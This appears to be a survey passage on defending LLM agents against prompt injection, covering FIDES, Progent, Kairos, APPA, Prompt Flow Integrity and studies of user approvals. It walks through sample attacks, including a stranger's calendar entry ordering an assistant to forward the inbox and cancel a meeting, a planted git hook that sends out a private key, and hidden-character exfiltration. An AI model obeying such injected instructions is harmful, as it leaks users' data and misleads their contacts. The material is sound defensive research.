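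Context minimization deals with hostile text in the user's own request. Suppose a customer asks a chatbot for a quote on a car and adds an instruction to give a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query for current offers. The software then deletes the customer's words from the context before the model writes its reply, so the instruction can't influence the quoted price.

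### Sending today's schedule to the boss

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate two of the patterns with the request "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". Suppose a stranger has sent the user an invitation that appears in today's calendar. The invitation's description contains instructions for the assistant to forward the user's inbox to an outside address and to tell John Doe that the afternoon's budget meeting is cancelled.

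Under plan-then-execute, the model writes this plan before it reads the calendar:

```
calendar.read(today)
email.write(____, "john.doe@company.com")
```

The software runs the first call and gives the model the day's entries, including the hostile one. The model then writes the text for the blank. It cannot carry out the order to forward the inbox, because the plan contains no call that reads the inbox and allows only one message, to John Doe. But the hostile entry is in the model's context when it fills the blank, so the message may well say that the budget meeting is cancelled.

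The dual-model pattern handles the same request in three steps:

| Step | Output of the privileged model | What the orchestrator does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `calendar.read(today)` | Stores the entries as `$VAR1` and returns only that name |
| 2 | A request to format `$VAR1` as a schedule | Gives the entries to the quarantined model and stores its output as `$VAR2` |
| 3 | `email.write($VAR2, "john.doe@company.com")` | Replaces `$VAR2` with the stored text and sends the message |

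The hostile entry reaches only the quarantined model, which has no tool for forwarding mail. That model can still put the false news about the meeting into `$VAR2`, and the orchestrator sends the text without checking what it means. So the two patterns protect the same things for this request. The dual-model pattern is more flexible in other cases because the privileged model never reads the untrusted text, so it can choose each step as it goes rather than commit to them all in advance.

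In both patterns, the calls and the recipient are like the fixed text of a parameterized query, and the message body is like a placeholder. The stranger controls what fills the placeholder but can't add an operation. That restriction is usually enough in SQL, because the database only stores the value or compares it with a column. But a message body goes to a person, who may act on it. If John Doe's assistant reads his mail, the body also becomes untrusted text in another agent's context.

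The recipient is safe only because the plan specifies it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also describe a privileged model that has the quarantined model find an email address in untrusted text, then sends mail to that address without seeing it. Whoever wrote the text could choose the recipient, even though the pattern worked as designed.

### Labels on values

A system can prevent this if it records where each argument came from. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that attaches two labels to every value. The integrity label marks the value as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the system combines values, the result is untrusted if any of the values is untrusted, and only people who may read all of the values may read the result. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one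 document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text that draws on both.

Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy. One possible rule allows a consequential call only if the call and its arguments are trusted. Another allows a call to send information only if every recipient has permission to read it. The second rule covers the disclosure of private mail, which Biba's policies did not address.

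If FIDES put every tool result into the context, a single untrusted email would make all later calls untrusted, as under the low-water-mark rule. FIDES therefore uses variables, as the dual-model pattern does, but replaces a value with a variable name only if showing the value would lower the context's label. The planning model can still read trusted parts of a result, such as a time that the mail system recorded, while a stranger's text appears only as a variable name.

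A call and its arguments can then have different labels. For a tool such as `send_message(recipient, message)`, a developer can require that the recipient and the choice of tool be trusted but allow the message to be untrusted. Under this rule, the schedule goes to John Doe, but a call fails if its recipient comes from a stranger's text.

Sometimes the planning model needs information about a hidden value. It can query a quarantined model and restrict the answer to yes or no, or to a fixed list. FIDES includes the answer's type in the answer's label, so a policy can allow an untrusted yes or no where it would reject an untrusted sentence. A yes or no carries one bit of information, which is too little to contain an instruction.

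Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful attacks without a defence and none with the policies enforced, whether or not the system hid values. The table shows how enforcement affected the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack. The middle column is for a system that tracks labels but puts every result into the context.

| Tasks | No enforcement | Labels without hiding | FIDES |
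|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Hiding recovered part of the loss in three of the four groups. In the travel tasks, the policy allowed many tools even after the agent had read untrusted text, so hiding helped little. GPT-4o also made mistakes with the variables. With o1, a model better at reasoning, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

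No attack succeeded, but that result depends on how Costa and colleagues assigned the labels. They marked as untrusted every field that an attack in the benchmark used. The test therefore shows that enforcement works when the labels are right, but it gives little evidence of how accurately an organization could label its own data.

#### Asking the user

Prompt Flow Integrity, which Kim and colleagues propose, also replaces untrusted text with names such as `#DATA0` and sends the text to a separate model. That model gets an access token with fewer rights. If an injection causes it to request a private file, a service such as an online drive can refuse the request.

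Unlike FIDES, the system asks the user whether to continue when untrusted text reaches a privileged tool, showing them the text, its source and the intended use. If the calendar counts as untrusted, the owner sees the message to John Doe before it goes out and can notice the false cancellation. FIDES would send the message without asking if its policy permitted untrusted message bodies.

With GPT-4o, attacks succeeded in 81% of the AgentDojo tasks when there was no defence and in none with Prompt Flow Integrity. But Kim and colleagues counted an attack as unsuccessful whenever the system raised an alert, because the user might then refuse. The result shows that the system raised an alert every time it should have, but the test involved no users who might have approved an attack.

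The system raised 1.49 alerts per task on AgentDojo, compared with 4.11 for an agent that asks about every tool call. Tasks took 63% longer and used 91% more tokens. The system also failed some tasks that the undefended agent completed. About three quarters of these failures occurred because the trusted model mishandled hidden data, for example by using an invalid name. Better models may make such failures less common, as o1 did for FIDES, without weakening the protection.

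### Rules checked at each tool call

Labels require software that follows every value through the agent. A simpler approach is to insert a check between an existing agent and its tools. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, compare every call with a list of rules about tool names and arguments. In simplified notation, the rules for the schedule request could be:

```
allow calendar.read when day == today
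allow email.write when recipient == "john.doe@company.com"
```

If a call matches no rule, Progent blocks it and returns an explanation so that the agent can continue with the rest of the task. The rules stop the agent from forwarding the inbox but, like the plan, they don't restrict the message body. They also don't check where an argument came from. If the rules permitted mail to anyone in the company, a stranger's text could determine which employee received the message.

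Nobody could write such rules by hand for every request, so a language model writes them. It produces the first set from the user's request alone, before the agent has read anything else. Some tasks need more than this first set. In Shi and colleagues' example, the user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The agent learns that it has to summarize recent mail and post the summary on Slack only after it opens the email.

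After a tool returns a result, a model can therefore propose new rules. Hostile text in the result may influence that proposal, so Progent does not rely on the model to judge whether it is safe. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that the current rules *P* allow, and let *P′* be the proposed rules. Progent adopts *P′* automatically only if

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Progent can apply new rules without approval if every call they allow was already allowed by the old ones. To check this, a solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true, searches for a call that only the new rules allow. If it finds one, the new rules need approval. For example, permission to use Slack requires approval, but once the agent has looked up the right Slack account, Progent can restrict messages to that account without further approval. If a hostile email then leads the model to propose a rule for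 sending mail to a stranger, the solver detects the added permission.

With GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% while maintaining task success. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved hostile tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. In these tests, Shi and colleagues approved every added permission automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the changes added permissions, so the reviewer would have had little to decide after checking the first set of rules.

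#### A replication with a small model

In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues repeated the AgentDojo test with a much weaker model and an attack designed for Progent. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, both acted as the agent and wrote the rules. They took the first eight tasks from each of three groups, paired each task with every attack in its group, and ran the full test three times.

The standard attack was an instruction placed in a tool result. The adaptive attack described the malicious action as a necessary step that the user had already authorized, to try to get the model writing the rules to permit it. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the share of user tasks completed under attack, both in percent.

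| Tasks | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0 / 31.9 | 1.9 / 31.9 | 3.7 / 31.0 |
| Slack | 58.3 / 47.5 | 10.8 / 20.8 | 4.2 / 19.2 |
| Workspace | 0.0 / 56.3 | 0.0 / 28.5 | 0.0 / 27.1 |
| Average | 25.8 / 45.2 | 4.2 / 27.1 | 2.6 / 25.8 |

Progent reduced the average attack success rate to about a sixth, and an adaptive attack did not raise it, but adaptive attacks broke most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. A plausible reason for the difference is that an attacker who has persuaded the model still needs a call that Progent's rules allow.

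But the evidence for this is thin. No attack on the workspace tasks succeeded even without a defence, so those results are not evidence of Progent's security. The only adaptive attack was written by hand, and its milder wording may have made the agent less likely to obey it even without Progent. Narisetty and colleagues did not try an attack that uses only permitted calls, which Progent cannot stop. They also work for a company that builds this kind of defence.

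With the defense, average task success fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls. A later test suggests that much of the loss in task success came from the small model. In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) ran Progent on AgentDojo with larger models. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, attack success fell from 47.0% to 11.5%, while task success under attack barely changed, from 59.8% to 57.6%. With Qwen3.6-35B, attack success fell from 28.3% to 5.4% and task success from 72.0% to 70.2%.

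Even with a stronger model, a defense can still lower the completion rate on some kinds of tasks. Hempel and colleagues also cite results from AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks in which the agent finds out what it has to do as it works. With GPT-4o and no attack, the agent completed 53.3% of these tasks without a defense and 6.7% with Progent.

### Values that pass through a model

Software can track a hidden value exactly when it only copies the value, but not when a model reads several values and writes new text. FIDES and Prompt Flow Integrity therefore assume that everything the model read contributed to the result. If a model summarizes nine trusted messages and an untrusted one, they treat the whole summary as untrusted. This is safe but can block a legitimate action that didn't depend on the untrusted message.

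#### Matching values as they leave

Hempel and colleagues call tracking values through a model's computation an open problem. Their system, Kairos, published in October 2026, works around it by comparing what goes into the agent with what comes out. The agent runs inside a virtual machine, and Kairos checks the file and network operations that cross its boundary. These checks cover scripts the agent writes and runs, which a check on tool calls can miss.

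Kairos keeps a record of every value the agent has received from a trusted source. When the agent attempts an action, the values that control it, such as a recipient, a web address or a command, must match a recorded value, ignoring spaces and capitalization. In the schedule example, John Doe's address passes if it came from an address book the owner trusts, but the stranger's outside address doesn't match any recorded value. The message body doesn't have to match, but Kairos searches it for data the policy marks as sensitive.

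An action that fails these checks may still be legitimate, so Kairos postpones the decision. It applies changes to a temporary copy of the files, holds back outgoing requests where it can, and lets the agent continue as if they had succeeded. Before the action becomes irreversible, a person or a second language model approves or refuses it.

The delay can reveal what an action was for. In Hempel and colleagues' example, an attacker uses a setup guide to tell a coding agent to install a hook, a script that runs whenever someone records a new version of the code. Many projects use hooks, so refusing them all would break ordinary work. Kairos lets the agent install the hook in the temporary copy. When the agent records a version, the hook runs and tries to send a private key to the attacker. Kairos blocks the transfer and gives this evidence to the second model, which rejects the hook as well.

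On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, Kairos reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of tasks when there was no attack, about the same as without a defence. When Hempel and colleagues made the system refuse every action it would otherwise have postponed, attack success stayed about the same, but the agent completed only 42.7% of tasks. The matching therefore provides most of the security, while deciding on postponed actions later lets the agent complete more tasks.

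The second model is also a weak point, because it has to read untrusted text to decide. When another language model rewrote the attacks over six rounds, 8.8% succeeded, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent. The successful attacks exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document. The virtual machine did not affect these results, because the benchmarks only simulate tools and Hempel and colleagues connected Kairos to them through an adapter.

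Matching also has limits. The search for sensitive data misses a secret that an injected agent encodes before sending. An attacker can also use a value that is already trusted. For example, a malicious calendar entry that redirected the schedule to another person in the owner's address book would pass the check.

#### Containing the untrusted text

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets an agent read untrusted text in a temporary branch, rather than trying to trace values more precisely. Reading such text always lowers the context's label, but the branch starts with a copy of the agent's context and its label. The agent reads the text there, returns an answer in a form fixed beforehand, and discards the rest.

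In one example, a support agent processes a public web page that reports a software fault. It opens a branch that may return only a ticket number, a severity level from a fixed list and a component name from another list. The page's author can't pass an instruction back through these fields but can make the branch report a minor fault as critical. Checking the form of an answer doesn't establish that it is true, so Kravchenko and colleagues let whoever deploys the system decide whether the main agent may treat the answer as trusted.

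APPA also checks a call's effects before running it. For example, if a tool would read a confidential ledger and email it in a single operation, APPA first works out what the label would be after the call, compares that label with the recipients, and blocks the call if they have no right to the ledger. A system that checked only the current label would allow the call, because the agent has not read the ledger yet.

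Kravchenko and colleagues observed no successful attacks on agents protected by APPA in 1,320 test runs on two benchmarks with three models. The agents completed between 64% and 91% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, model and prompt. On Bench-Corp, an office-work benchmark, removing the branches lowered task success with one model to 56.5%, so containment contributed much of the usefulness. APPA also did much better than FIDES on Bench-Corp, but that comparison is less informative because Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the FIDES policies themselves and left out several restrictions that the benchmark tests, such as those on the exact recipient of a message.

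### What the checks miss

#### Misleading text

All these systems restrict which actions an agent takes, but they have much less control over the content of its text. Under FIDES, an instruction in one of three emails can make the quarantined model write an empty summary, which still goes to the right person. Progent does not try to stop text on a seller's web page from influencing an agent to pick that seller's product from several that the user would accept. A label can show the user that part of an answer came from a stranger, but not whether that part is true.

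A permitted message can also carry stolen information. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that answers an attacker's email using information from the owner's recent mail. Hidden text in the email could make the assistant look up additional private facts and encode them in the reply with invisible characters, so the owner could read the reply carefully and still approve it. Confidentiality labels help here because the system can use them to block sending private mail to that recipient, whatever the message looks like.

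A stricter policy could require the message body to be trusted too. The false cancellation would then never reach John Doe, but the assistant also couldn't send him any schedule that included a meeting proposed by an outsider.

#### Indirect leaks

Confidentiality labels apply to information that the agent copies, but the agent's choice of actions can also reveal information. Suppose a user asks an agent to open a company's website if a confidential email mentions a merger with that company. The request to the website contains nothing from the email, but anyone who knows about the instruction and sees the visit learns that the email mentions the merger.

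FIDES does not prevent this. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee that would, but judged it too restrictive for practical use because it would essentially forbid any call with publicly visible effects after a call that may read confidential data. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such side channels in their own system, which also tracks the origin of values.

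#### Wrong labels

Every label depends on someone's decision about what to trust. In an example from Kim and colleagues that closely resembles the schedule request, a user asks the agent to send the day's schedule to Alice. The user has marked the calendar as trusted, so Prompt Flow Integrity puts the entries directly into the context of the model that has access to all the tools, and raises no alert when that model sends the email.

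This is reasonable if only the owner can write to the calendar. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list calendar invitations among the ways an attacker can reach an assistant. If the calendar accepts invitations from strangers, an attacker's entry gets a trusted label, and the software correctly enforces its policy based on that wrong label. The mistake is similar to pasting a visitor's text into the template of a parameterized query.

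Developers can reduce the danger by choosing a safe default for unlabelled data. Prompt Flow Integrity treats such data as untrusted, which produces more alerts. Narisetty and colleagues report that the deployed form of FIDES treats it as trusted, so a forgotten label creates a gap that may go unnoticed. APPA marks it as unknown and lets the agent continue until a sensitive call depends on it. It then blocks the call unless an approved procedure can assign a label.

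## Tasks in which outside text has to choose the action

Suppose a user tells the email assistant, "If this email asks for a meeting, add it to my calendar." The assistant can't decide whether to call the calendar tool until it has read the email, so a stranger's text has to influence what the assistant does.

Costa and colleagues give a formal test for such tasks. Let *S*(*d*) be the set of action sequences, each made up of tool calls and a final answer, that solve the task when the data is *d*. A task is data-independent if

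⋂ *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅

where the intersection runs over all the data the agent might meet. In other words, at least one sequence works whatever the data turns out to be. The calendar request fails this test. If the email asks for a meeting, every correct sequence creates an event, and if it doesn't, no correct sequence does. The task is therefore data-dependent.

### How much the text decides

FIDES can still handle the request without showing the email to the model that has the tools. A quarantined model reads the email and answers only yes or no. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into a fixed form, and the planning model passes that form to the calendar tool under a variable name. The policy has to accept the untrusted yes, which carries only one bit. Costa and colleagues left restricted answers out of the version they tested, since most AgentDojo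 tasks didn't need them. They found no successful attacks, but that result is not evidence about this step.

Other requests leave more to the email:

| What the email decides | Example | What a hostile sender can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Whether to add a meeting | The prepared action happens or doesn't |
| One item from a short list | Whether to schedule a meeting, send an out-of-office reply or forward the email | Any action on the list |
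| Free text | The title and guests of the meeting | Any content in the arguments left open |
| The whole sequence | "Do what this email asks" | Anything the software permits |

If the quarantined model can answer only yes or no, the assistant needs one privilege, to create one event, and the user has accepted both outcomes in advance. This limit holds even if the sender completely controls the quarantined model. But a yes or no can still do harm if one of the outcomes is harmful, as in "if this sounds urgent, send the sender my notes". Tracing the text doesn't help here. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that such a condition can change an agent's actions without leaving a data trail, since no word of the email has to appear in the resulting call. Allowing only one event per email also doesn't limit the total, because a sender who writes a hundred emails can create a hundred events.

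A short list of actions is safe only if it would be safe to let the sender choose any item on it, which is the intersection rule applied to each item. Forwarding an email to a colleague the user named may meet this condition, but forwarding it to an address in the email does not.

Even when the tool is fixed, free text lets an outsider choose its arguments. If a calendar tool sends invitations, a stranger who supplies the guest list can make the owner's account send them to anyone. The software can prevent this by allowing only the owner and the sender as guests. It can't limit an event's title to a few allowed values in the same way, so the title may contain instructions that another agent reads later.

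When an email determines the whole sequence of actions, the request no longer limits what the agent can do. In many of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the agent is asked to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocks most of these tasks by design. The only remaining limit is which actions the owner lets the text's author request.

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) compared attack success across three kinds of task: those where the user specified everything, those where the user named the action but left its details to outside text, and those where the user named no action. Attacks succeeded much more often in the third kind. A likely reason is that an injected order then looks like the kind of text the user told the agent to obey. Ma and colleagues add that people usually leave details open when they delegate, so fully specified tasks are not typical.

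Standard tests contain few open-ended tasks. Costa and colleagues classify about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as data-dependent. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only 6 that require the agent to change its plan as it works. The counts probably differ because Li and colleagues treat a task like "pay the bill in this file" as predictable even though the file determines the payment, since the agent's steps are to read the file and then send money.

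Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks in which the agent must follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. Defences that depend on an initial plan lost much of their usefulness on these tasks. Some filters that remove suspicious instructions cut task completion to nearly zero because they could not distinguish the helpful instructions from the attacks.

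### Coding agents

A coding agent reads and changes a software project and runs commands on the programmer's computer. Much of what it reads is instructions for it to follow. The project's folder, called a repository, often contains a file named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md with commands for setting up the project and rules for writing code. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) explains that the agent puts this file into its context when a session starts and keeps it there throughout.

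Suppose AGENTS.md contains the line "Run `make test` before every commit", and a programmer on the project wants the agent to obey it. A stranger then proposes a change to the file, and the programmer opens the proposed version and asks the agent to review it. The file is now data to review, but the agent has also loaded it as guidance. Both uses are legitimate, and nothing in the text shows which one applies. An issue report, in which a user describes a fault, can also be both data and instructions. If the programmer tells the agent to "fix this issue", the report becomes part of the task, including any steps it gives for reproducing the fault.

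How much authority AGENTS.md should have depends on who wrote it, which can't be determined from the file's name or location. Its instructions carry the programmer's authority if the programmer wrote them, but a file that came with a project downloaded from the internet was written by a stranger. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) cautiously treats AGENTS.md, the project's documentation and comments in the code as untrusted. It controls what the agent can do instead of relying on the agent to ignore these files.

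The most important tool to control is the shell. An unrestricted command can read secrets, install software, rewrite the project's history or reach the network, all with the user's privileges. An argument vector gives no protection here:

```
["sh", "-c", command]
```

The operating system passes `command` to the shell intact, but the shell then runs the whole string, which the model wrote. In the line-counting program, the vector kept a visitor's file name from changing the command that the programmer had written. A coding agent has no fixed command to protect. Removing the shell doesn't change this, since the model can also output `["rm", "-r", "src"]`.

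A list of approved commands helps less than it seems to. The vector `["make", "test"]` fixes every argument, but `make` runs instructions from the repository's Makefile. Anyone who can edit that file, including the agent itself, controls what the approved command does.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider three designs for a software-engineering agent:

- **Confirmation.** The agent asks before it downloads a package or publishes code. Frequent questions remove much of the benefit of automation, and a hijacked agent can avoid them. Instead of downloading a malicious package, it can add a line to the code that requires the package and wait for the programmer to install it.
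- **Sandboxing.** The agent may use only trusted documentation and code when it performs sensitive actions. This is safer but considerably less useful.
- **Strict formatting.** A quarantined model converts outside code and documentation into a formal description of the available functions, with names of at most 30 characters, for example. An injection is unlikely to survive the conversion, but the agent loses all explanations and examples.

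The malicious package shows how an attack can take effect outside a sandbox. The agent may have no network access, but its code later runs on a machine that does, with the rights of whoever runs it. This resembles a second-order SQL injection, in which stored input causes harm when a later query uses it.

Santos de Moura and Güler (2026), in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, tested whether a malicious instruction file makes agents write code that works but is insecure. They ran Claude Code and OpenCode on 36 tasks, using three models in total. The files changed the share of secure solutions by −8 to +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern. This is mildly reassuring, though 36 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Claude Code named the file in about two thirds of its final messages, while OpenCode mentioned it almost only in its reasoning. Agents sometimes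 wrote vulnerable code even when they flagged the file as an attack.

Developers also put security rules in these files. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) cites a survey of 2,303 instruction files, 14.8% of which had content about security. The paper examines whether Claude Code has an enforceable setting for each such rule, since the model may not follow a rule that is only written in the file.

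### Approval by the user

Tasks like these need a way for the agent to regain privileges after it has read untrusted text. Kravchenko and colleagues observe that without one, the agent remains stuck without those privileges. Endorsement is a deliberate decision by a trusted party or check to raise the trust level of some data. Narisetty and colleagues call endorsement from a trusted channel the only legitimate way to move to a higher level in Biba's model.

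In the calendar example, the software shows the owner the proposed event, and the owner approves it. The event then has the owner's authority, although a stranger suggested it. The approval should cover only that exact call. If the owner marked the whole email as trusted, every instruction in it would gain the owner's authority, including any the owner had overlooked.

The safety that endorsement restores therefore depends on the owner's attention. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned tasks, such as reading bank transactions or announcing publicly that the user was travelling. People who decided on every action blocked about 60% of the excess ones. When a model handled the clear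 cases and referred the rest to people, they blocked 54%.

A third group set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This group blocked only about 40% of excess actions. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and they then approved two thirds of the excess actions they were asked about. They had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 excess actions that went ahead.

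Some of those approvals were probably reasonable. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. The participants had no real money or privacy at stake, and Yan recruited part of the third group separately, so assignment to groups was not fully random. Still, the experiment included no attacker trying to make a harmful request look ordinary.

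Programmers, who understand the requests better, also report uneven attention. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". The paper also cites a 93% approval rate for requests from Claude Code. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most requests may deserve approval.

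Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The share was nearly as high, at 61%, among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. It was 70% among those who knew of security or privacy problems with agents, and 43% among those who reported none. This last difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavier use might explain both the knowledge of problems and the habit of approving actions without close review.

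These surveys rely on volunteers' self-reports, so the agreement between them matters more than the exact percentages. Inspecting line-by-line comparisons of old and new code may help, since developers who did so were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without checking. Wu and colleagues suggest that such a comparison gives people something concrete to check. A long shell command is harder to check this way than a calendar event with a date and two names.

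### The request or the agent's purpose

Software can ask the user fewer questions if it can work out which actions are acceptable. It can derive a policy from the user's request, as Progent does for its first rules. Other systems check whether each tool call serves the request. A policy derived from "summarize my mail" can exclude sending, but one derived from "do what this email asks" excludes almost nothing. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also warns that a request can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated one may ask for more than the user intended.

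The other source is the purpose the agent was deployed for. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, a Microsoft paper by Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026), describes extracting a profile from the organization's rules, the agent's role and the developer's configuration, in that order of priority. The profile lists the agent's mission, permitted tasks, tools, data and prohibitions. The user's request is judged against this profile and is not itself a source of authority. For instance, a travel agent should refuse to work through a file of attack code, while a security agent may be deployed to do that.

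On more than 10,000 recorded AgentDojo runs, a detector with the profile scored 0.949, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of attacks from harmless runs. AlignmentCheck, which compares an agent's behaviour with the user's request, scored 0.909. A detector with the agent's raw configuration instead of a profile scored 0.897, so how the purpose is written down seems to matter. All three detectors are language models and can make mistakes.

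An agent's permissions can be based on its stated purpose or on the user's request. The stated purpose still sets a limit when the request is vague or contains a stranger's text. For example, an assistant deployed for scheduling has no reason to pay an invoice, even if an email contains instructions to do so. But the purpose has to cover every task the agent might get. An email assistant's purpose includes sending mail, so a policy based on purpose alone wouldn't stop it from sending mail during a task that only requires a summary. The software could permit only actions that both policies allow. The purpose-based policy adds little for a general coding agent, because writing software can involve almost any command.

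### Whether least privilege is defined

Least privilege limits a program to what its job requires, so applying it requires knowing the job. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) contrasts agents with ordinary apps. An app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can present a list of permissions when the user installs it. The right policy for an agent is known only once the user specifies a task, and a follow-up request may change it. According to *Agent-Sentry* (2026), even an agent built for a single use has this problem, because the model works out the steps as it goes and nobody knows the full set beforehand.

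*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same dependence on tasks: least privilege could be more precise for agents than it has ever been for people. Companies give employees permissions by role because nobody could reissue them for each piece of work. An agent's task arrives as text that software can read, so the software can compute new permissions every time. An agent can't misuse a credential it never receives, however capable or badly misled it is.

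Both answers are right about some tasks. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) points out that an agent needs only two read-only tools to summarize the open issues of one repository, and software can grant exactly those. The calendar request is data-dependent, but its privileges are also fixed in advance, since the assistant may read one email and create at most one event. Software can therefore sometimes set the permitted actions before the assistant reads the data that determines which one it takes.

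"Fix the failing test" is harder. The agent may discover halfway through that it needs a newer version of a package, which requires network access that nobody foresaw. The same paper notes that the authority a task requires can change as the work reveals new subgoals. Granting everything such a task might need would give most tasks too much authority, but if the software grants only what the request clearly implies, the agent has to ask for more, and its reason for asking may come from a file that a stranger wrote. As in Progent, the software can remove privileges based on such a file, but adding them requires an endorsement.

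When the task is "do what this email asks", recomputing the assistant's permissions after reading the email would defeat their purpose. If an attacker writes an email telling the assistant to forward the inbox, the least privilege the task requires is still well defined, but it includes forwarding the inbox because the attacker chose the action. The owner has to set the limit independently of the email, by deciding what its sender may ask for.
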